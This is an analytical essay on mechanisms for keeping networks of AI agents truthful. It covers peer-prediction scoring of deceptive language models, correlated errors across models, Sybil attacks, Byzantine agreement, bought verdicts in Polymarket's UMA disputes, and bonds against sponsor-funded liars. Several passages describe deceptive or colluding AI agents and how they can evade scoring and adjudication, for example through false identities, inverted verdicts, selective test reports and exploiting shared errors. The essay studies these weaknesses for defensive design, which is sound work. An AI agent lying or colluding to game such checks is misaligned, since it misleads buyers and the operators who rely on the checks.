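Here I limits how much one answer can reveal about another, L limits how far the models' expectations differ, and A is the number of possible answers. With I and L both at 1, ε at 0.1, δ at 0.05 and four possible answers, the formula calls for about 1,500 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to 1,000 characters, it calls for more than a million of each. Smaller groups may work just as well, since the formula gives a sufficient number, not the minimum. But its guarantee does not cover the groups in the researchers' experiments, many of which had only four participants.

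In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The expert was about a sixtieth of the model's size. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy and did better than training on the verdicts of a judge 50 times larger than the expert.

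Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separated honest from deceptive answers. When they asked a model to grade the answers directly, it did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and relies heavily on the helper, so an honest helper improves its predictions a lot and a deceptive one makes them much worse.

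The results were uneven, however. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, an honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored a deceptive copy on 80% of questions. When that 3-billion-parameter model was the expert and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered, the honest copy scored higher on only 44%. In another test, scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, while direct grading by a model of that size did much better. An operator that has a capable judge it can trust should therefore probably have the judge grade answers directly.

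The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across topics in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The claims that agents exchange about products and events are more like general knowledge than mathematics, so the method may work poorly on them.

Honest participants may also need to be in the majority. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones when they made up at least half the group, though the small expert usually still favoured honesty. Most of the deceptive models had been told to deceive, so these tests show whether the scores can detect deception. They don't show whether a model that could gain by lying would stop.

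### Scoring a whole batch of verdicts

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes games in which one model answers questions and three others judge whether each answer is correct. The system rewards the judges according to how their verdicts relate to one another, and adjusts how each judge gives its verdicts to increase the reward. The majority verdict then guides the model that writes the answers. The method works without retraining any of the models.

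For each pair of judges, the system splits the questions into two batches and counts four things in each: how often both judges said "correct" (a), how often only the first did (b), how often only the second did (c), and how often neither did (d). It then calculates the determinant

a × d − b × c

and multiplies the results from the two batches.

If two judges are each right 80% of the time on batches of 50 answers, half of which are correct, a and d average 17 while b and c average 8. The determinant of these averages is 17 × 17 − 8 × 8 = 225. If one judge marks every answer correct, two of the counts are zero and so is the determinant. For yes-or-no verdicts, the determinant measures the same thing as agreement above chance. Dividing 225 by 50² gives 0.09, which is half of the 0.18 in the earlier scheme.

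Because this scheme multiplies the two determinants, a judge that inverts all its verdicts while the other stays honest loses nothing. Both determinants become −225, and their product is the same as for two honest judges. In the earlier scheme, the same inversion loses 0.18. Chen and colleagues' proof of truthfulness allows for this exception, and their system keeps each judge's behaviour close to a starting point that they assume to be truthful. Judges that report a shared irrelevant feature get more than honest judges do. With 25 answers in each of a and d, each determinant is 625, and the reward is nearly eight times as large.

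The proof also assumes that all questions come from the same distribution, that each judge follows the same strategy on every question, and that the judges' errors are independent once the truth is given. Chen and colleagues justify the last assumption by noting that the judges run separately, but models that learned the same mistakes can still make the same errors. Two of the three judges were from the Qwen family or built on it, and one of those two also wrote the answers.

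The system did improve accuracy. On science questions from ARC-Challenge, the majority was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the figures were 70.7% and 60.0%. Part of the gain came from improving the weaker judges. The best single judge had already scored 82.9% and 62.7% before the game, so the group improved on it by about 4 and 8 points. Agreement can do little to improve accuracy when all the judges are weak on a subject. On GPQA, a set of very difficult four-choice questions, the majority was right only 22.5% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.

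### When models make the same mistakes

Shared errors can raise the payments without making the reports any more accurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models are both wrong. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, it is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

For two checkers that are each wrong 20% of the time, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. They are also both right more often, by the same 0.16ρ, so the payment for agreement above chance rises to

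0.18 + 0.32ρ

Researchers tested 15 open models on false claims, using one type of probe to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. At those values, checkers from the same family would earn 0.30 and checkers from different families would earn 0.26. The same-family pair would earn more because it has more errors in common, although it is no more accurate.

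Using checkers from different companies may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues found that two models from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for two from the same family. When the verdicts were read another way, models from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. They also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much independent information as two votes.

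*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which Bauer cites, compares more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set of tests, the figures were 42% and 13%. The results suggest that the problem could grow, because more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

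The problem can be worse in specialized subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting couldn't identify which one.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the models' correlation must come from events that nobody could have foreseen, but so must some of the human forecasters' correlation.

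Shared errors also penalize an agent for reporting the truth. Suppose an agent phones the manufacturer and learns that a wristband doesn't exist, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the other checker believed the promoter's articles. If it reports "false", it has a 30% chance of matching the other checker and earns 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 on average. If it reports "true", it earns 0.20 on average, so it has a reason to repeat a claim it knows is false, even without a bribe.

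An operator can detect some shared errors without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. Depending on the test, this method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers. But it misses a shared error when the models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. It would therefore miss agents' shared belief in the wristband if they accepted the claim that it exists and rejected the claim that it doesn't.

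Giving the checkers different sources and collecting their reports before they talk is more useful, since discussion makes groups conform. If the second checker consults a separate record that is right 80% of the time, the agent that phoned the manufacturer can expect to earn 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 for reporting that the wristband doesn't exist, and to lose 0.30 for claiming that it does.

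## What can colluding or outside-funded liars still do?

The second checker in the wristband example helps only if a different party runs it. If the promoter runs both checkers, they can agree on anything and collect the payment for agreeing. Bonds, ratings and votes depend on similar conditions. Different names have to belong to different parties, enough participants have to be honest, a verdict has to cost more than it is worth to the buyer, and a liar has to gain less from being believed than it stands to lose.

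### One party under many names

In a Sybil attack, one party acts through many false identities. AI agents make this easy, because a company can start a thousand agents almost as cheaply as one. Those agents can then rate the same product, fill a jury or pass for a thousand independent sources.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) proves how little a network can do to stop one party from posing as several if nobody has the authority to certify identities. To check whether two names belong to different parties, an agent has to ask both for something one party couldn't deliver alone, such as solutions to two hard computational puzzles within a minute. A liar can still pass such a test in several ways.

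- A party with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants.
- If the names take the test at different times, one computer can pass it again and again.
- If accepted members can vouch for new ones, a liar with enough accepted names can admit as many more as it likes.

Douceur concludes that the test works only if everyone has nearly equal resources and the whole network tests every name at once, conditions that no large network can meet. AI agents' resources are especially unequal, since some agents run on a laptop and others in a data centre.

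False identities also weaken bonds. In Van Alstyne's scheme, where the bond goes to a successful challenger, a liar that expects exposure could challenge itself under another name and get the money back. The operator can prevent this by keeping part of every lost bond. If it keeps half of a bond of 200, the liar loses at least 100. But an honest challenger who pays a fee of 10 then needs a 10% chance of success to break even, instead of 5%.

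### Why newcomers meet distrust

A liar that uses only one name at a time can still drop it after a lie, as the GPT-4o sellers sometimes did. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how this harms everyone else. Participants meet in random pairs, and each one either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A cheater earns 2 from a cooperative partner, who loses 1. Others can punish a cheater in the next round if names are permanent, but if new names are free, the cheater can return under one and nobody can tell it from a real newcomer.

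The group can still deter cheating by treating all newcomers badly. If newcomers replace a tenth of the participants in each round, the paper's formula implies that established members must exploit newcomers in about 58% of their meetings with them to make cheating and rejoining as a newcomer unprofitable. The group then earns about 5% less than it would under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better.

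In a network that exchanges claims, agents would probably disbelieve newcomers. This protects the network from liars who use new names, but it also means that agents take longer to believe a true warning from a new agent.

A network that charges an entry fee can trust newcomers at once. But the fee has to hurt a cheater more than cheating helps, and the same fee hurts rich participants less than poor ones. Suppose membership is worth 10 to everyone, cheating once gains 1, and each unit of the fee hurts a poor participant by 1 and a rich one by 0.01. The fee then has to exceed 100 to stop the rich participant from cheating and rejoining, but the poor one won't pay more than 10. A fee between 10 and 100 would therefore exclude honest participants who are poor and still fail to deter rich cheaters.

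Certified identities avoid that problem, but they require trusting whoever certifies them. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reviewed 90 papers and found that about half either recommended certification or offered no solution. Friedman and Resnick describe a version that protects privacy. An applicant writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside. The certifier checks that this person has never applied before, then signs the envelope. The carbon paper copies that signature onto the letter, giving the applicant a certified pseudonym that the certifier has never seen. Encryption can do the same electronically.

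The certifier still has to recognize people who apply twice. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where each person who attends in person gets one online persona. This is an early form of proof of personhood, which shows that a distinct human is behind an account without revealing who they are. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two, which deals with the problem of reused resources.

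Proof of personhood limits each person to one identity, but one person may have good reasons to run a hundred agents. The network would therefore have to give all of that person's agents a single combined vote. A well-funded liar could also pay people to lend it their identities. Having to pay for extra identities would stop poorly funded liars more reliably than well-funded ones.

### How many liars a group can withstand

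Suppose agent A checks whether a supplier is open and reports to B and C. B and C then compare the reports they received. B heard "open" from A, but C says A told it "closed". Either A gave them different answers or C is lying, and B can't tell which.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) proves that three participants cannot solve this problem by exchanging ordinary messages. A group needs more than 3f participants to withstand f liars, and four are enough for one liar. With a fourth agent, D, the three that receive A's report tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority. If C lies about what an honest A reported, B still has two correct reports and one false one. If A is the liar, B, C and D all compare the same three reports and reach the same decision.

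Signatures remove this limit. If A signs its reports and nobody can forge its signature, C can't invent an answer from A, and two contradictory signed reports expose A as the liar. Honest participants can then agree no matter how many liars there are. But with the method in the paper, ten participants that want to withstand three liars may have to send over 3,000 messages to settle one value, although they can combine some of them.

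The limit is based on the number of participants, so false identities undermine it. Without signatures, ten honest agents can withstand four liars but not five, and one party can pose as all five. Signatures don't prevent this, because each false identity can have its own.

More importantly, the guarantee covers only agreement, not truth. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and their method ensures only that everyone uses the same ones. Six honest agents that have all read the promoter's articles can agree that the wristband exists. Lamport and colleagues also argue that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and that neither plan can then be called bad. That is reasonable for battle plans, but when honest agents are evenly split over whether a product exists, one answer is wrong,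 and a single liar can tip the group towards it.

### Buying the verdict

Bonds need an adjudicator, and a liar may find it cheaper to influence the adjudicator than to be honest. The prediction market Polymarket has shown how this could happen with large sums at stake. People there bet on questions such as whether two countries will sign a deal by a certain date. After the event, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond. If nobody disputes the answer within a set time, it stands. Otherwise, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on it, and those who vote for the losing side lose some of their tokens.

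*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that people dispute only about 1.5% of proposed answers. It also reports that the system relies on the condition that buying enough tokens to control a vote costs more than anyone could gain from a false verdict.

An attack costs less than the price of the tokens, because the attacker can sell them afterwards. Suppose enough tokens to win a vote are worth 20 million, and the scandal over a false verdict lowers their price by 15%. The attacker loses 3 million on the tokens, so the attack is profitable if the verdict is worth 4 million to them. The penalty for voting wrongly doesn't deter them, because the system treats the winning side as right. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such markets, adds that if an attack lowers the token's price, the next attack becomes cheaper.

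The best-known dispute was over a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April 2025. Polymarket settled it as "yes" on 25 March, although the two sides had not reached an agreement. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* describes a large UMA holder swaying the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that its users had expected a different result but gave no refunds. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* relays a report that one holder used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes.

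That is an allegation. A quarter of the votes also isn't a majority, so other holders must have voted "yes" too, and some may have done so to protect their tokens. People who spoke to DL News said the penalty leads holders to vote as they expect others to vote, and one holder admitted voting against their own view of a market. These holders are in a similar position to the agent that phoned the manufacturer but earned more by repeating the common error. To win a vote, a large holder may only need to convince the others that its side will win.

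Evidence from 2026 suggests that the conditions for a bought verdict are common. A Wall Street Journal analysis linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, as reported in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money riding on the result, and in most disputes the ten largest wallets held over half of the voting power. In April 2026, votes settled 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. Trading volume counts every resale of a bet, so less money than that depended on the verdicts. In July, Vigna (2026) reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* on a lawsuit that alleges the process is open to manipulation.

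Drawing a small panel of voters at random is one of the best-known defenses. An attacker with 25% of the votes has a 10% chance of a majority on a panel of five and less than 2% on a panel of fifteen. A losing party can therefore appeal to a larger panel, though this takes more time and a higher fee. Appealing helps only if the attacker holds a minority of the votes. An attacker with 60% wins 68% of the time on a panel of five and 79% on a panel of fifteen.

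Secret ballots make it harder for voters to copy a large holder's vote. UMA already hides votes until the poll closes, but voters can still argue over a case beforehand in an online chatroom, as Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes. Banning voters who have a stake in the outcome would require knowing who owns which account. One voter who lost a position in a UMA group over conflicts of interest told the Journal that people without a stake don't know enough to judge.

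An AI adjudicator has no bets of its own. *SoK* cites a 2025 test in which language models settled 1,660 Polymarket questions with 89.3% accuracy, and current models would probably do better. But a model that searches the web for evidence can read a promoter's articles, so a liar might influence the verdict without paying any voter. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* proposes using models as a middle layer, with people still deciding the ambiguous cases. Polymarket's rival Kalshi rules on disputes itself, which makes one regulated company responsible for the verdict but requires users to trust it.

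### Paid from outside the network

A bond can fail to deter a lie even when the adjudicator is honest, because the liar's expected loss has to exceed the gain from lying. A state or company may gain far more from a false belief than any sale in the network would earn. This gain, V, might come from a rival's lost customers, a rise in a share price or the result of an election.

Suppose a merchant gains an extra 2,000 by lying about a battery, the bond is 10,000, and the adjudicator rules against 40% of false claims and 1% of true ones. A lying merchant expects to lose 4,000 of its bond, which is more than the 2,000 it gains, so it stays honest. An honest merchant expects to lose only 100 to a mistaken ruling, which is acceptable if its claim earns 3,000.

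Suppose a competitor pays for a campaign claiming that the merchant's batteries catch fire, and would gain 500,000 if people believed it. The same bond costs the campaign 4,000 on average. To deter the campaign, the bond would have to exceed 1.25 million. If every speaker had to post that much, mistaken rulings would cost an honest merchant 12,500 per claim, more than the 3,000 it earns.

If h is what an honest claim earns, a single bond can deter the campaign without driving out honest speakers only if

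V / h < (share of false claims punished) / (share of true claims punished)

In this example, the right-hand side is 40 and V/h is 167. Even an adjudicator that caught every false claim would have to rule against fewer than 0.6% of the true ones.

Setting a higher bond for more damaging claims avoids burdening ordinary merchants, but the operator then has to estimate V, which the sponsor will hide. An honest tester who has found that the batteries really do catch fire would also have to post more than a million. An investor could put up the money, as Van Alstyne suggests, but people would keep using the batteries while someone checked the evidence.

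A sponsor can also promise to cover an agent's lost bonds, and the agent then has no financial reason to be honest. Penalties on the sponsor would work better, but someone has to trace the payments first, which is difficult if the sponsor works through intermediaries or lives in another country.

The network can also reduce V by ending the belief sooner. Suppose the belief earns the sponsor 5,000 a day for 100 days, but a ruling against the claim would end it on day 2. If 40% of cases end in such a ruling, the campaign earns 304,000 on average, and the bond has to exceed 760,000 to make the campaign unprofitable. If 99% do, the campaign earns 14,900 on average, and a bond of just over 15,000 is enough. Fast and nearly certain exposure could make an affordable bond work even against a rich sponsor. This assumes that agents stop believing the claim after the ruling, but in Yu and colleagues'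 experiment, more than a quarter of the honest agents still accepted the false claim after the platform's notice.

### Claims that a penalty can't reach

A careful liar can mislead people without making a false statement. Suppose good batteries pass a certain test 80% of the time and poor ones 40%, and a buyer thinks either kind equally likely. A seller tests its battery ten times, gets four passes and six failures, and reports the four passes. Every report is true. A buyer who assumes there were only four tests puts the odds at

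(0.8/0.4)⁴ = 16 to 1

in favour of a good battery, a probability of 94%. Including the six failures multiplies those odds by (0.2/0.6)⁶, or 1/729, and lowers the probability to 2%.

An adjudicator that checks each statement separately would find nothing to punish. Colluding agents can hide the selection even better if each reports only one passing result. Requiring sellers to register every test before they run it would let buyers see which results are missing. But this adds work for honest sellers, and a seller can still run trials in secret and register only a test it expects to pass. Bertomeu and Cheynel's penalties for deception would also cover such cases.

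Vague statements escape penalties because challengers can't prove them false. Tunçer's *Decentralized Curation* proposes a bond system for news in which a challenge can succeed because a claim is untestable, so an author who posts a bond on a vague claim risks losing it. But honest judgments, such as a reviewer's opinion that a jacket is comfortable, can't carry a bond either. An earlier version of the system, launched in 2023, attracted little activity.

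Precise wording is hard to achieve even when everyone wants it. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the contract was held up by a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent". *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) describes another dispute, over whether a limited test was enough for Polymarket's own US platform to count as going "live" in 2025. Whoever interprets such a word has real power over the outcome, so liars have a reason to influence them.

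Dishonest forecasts are hard to punish because honest ones can also turn out wrong. Under a scoring rule, a forecaster with no other interests does best by reporting honestly, but an outside payment changes this. Suppose a forecaster loses 100 × (q − p)² on average by reporting q when it believes p, and a sponsor pays it 0.5 for each percentage point it adds to the report. It earns the most by adding 25 points, so it reports 55% when it believes 30%. Over 100 such forecasts the exaggeration would be obvious, since about 30 of the events would happen instead of 55. Over ten forecasts the gap could easily look like bad luck, and a forecaster that keeps changing its name never builds up a long record.

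Some claims can be tested only after many years. Suppose a speaker posts a bond of 200 for ten years without interest, when the money could earn 10% a year elsewhere. Locking up the money costs an honest speaker about 123 in today's terms. A liar who is certain to lose the bond pays only 77 more, so honest speakers bear most of the cost that a liar does. Paying interest on the bond fixes this, but it doesn't recover what buyers lost in the meantime.

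### Honest speakers who stay silent

Penalties for false claims also threaten people and agents that honestly report beliefs they aren't sure of. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that a charger overheats. A true warning would save buyers 1,000, and a false one would cost them 100, so the warning is worth 560 on average. But the agent gains only 1 from giving it. If a warning requires a bond of 200 and the adjudicator rules against half of all false claims, the agent expects to lose 40 on the bond, so it will stay silent unless it cares about the buyers.

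An operator could easily miss that a penalty has silenced honest agents and left the liars in place, because the share of true claims can still rise. Suppose a network has 100 claims: 40 from honest agents that are right 95% of the time, 50 from honest agents that are right 60% of the time, and 10 false claims from liars whose sponsor covers their losses. Of these claims, 68% are true. A penalty that silences only the less accurate honest agents raises this to 76%, but it removes 30 true claims and leaves all 10 of the liars' claims.

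A network can protect unsure speakers by letting them state how confident they are and scoring the stated probability. An agent that reports a 60% risk then loses little if the charger turns out to be safe. But a liar can also report 60%, and catching the liar takes a long record of its reports under one name.

The operator could instead punish lies but not honest errors. Lying could be easier to prove for agents than for people, because an agent's records may show what it had read. But a liar's operator controls those records and can keep unwelcome evidence away from the agent that makes the claim. Operators would then have a reason to keep their agents ignorant, unless the rules also required agents to do some checking before making a claim.

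When bonds are voluntary, unsure agents can still speak without posting one. But as bonds become more common, listeners trust unbonded claims less, so they may ignore an honest but uncertain warning.
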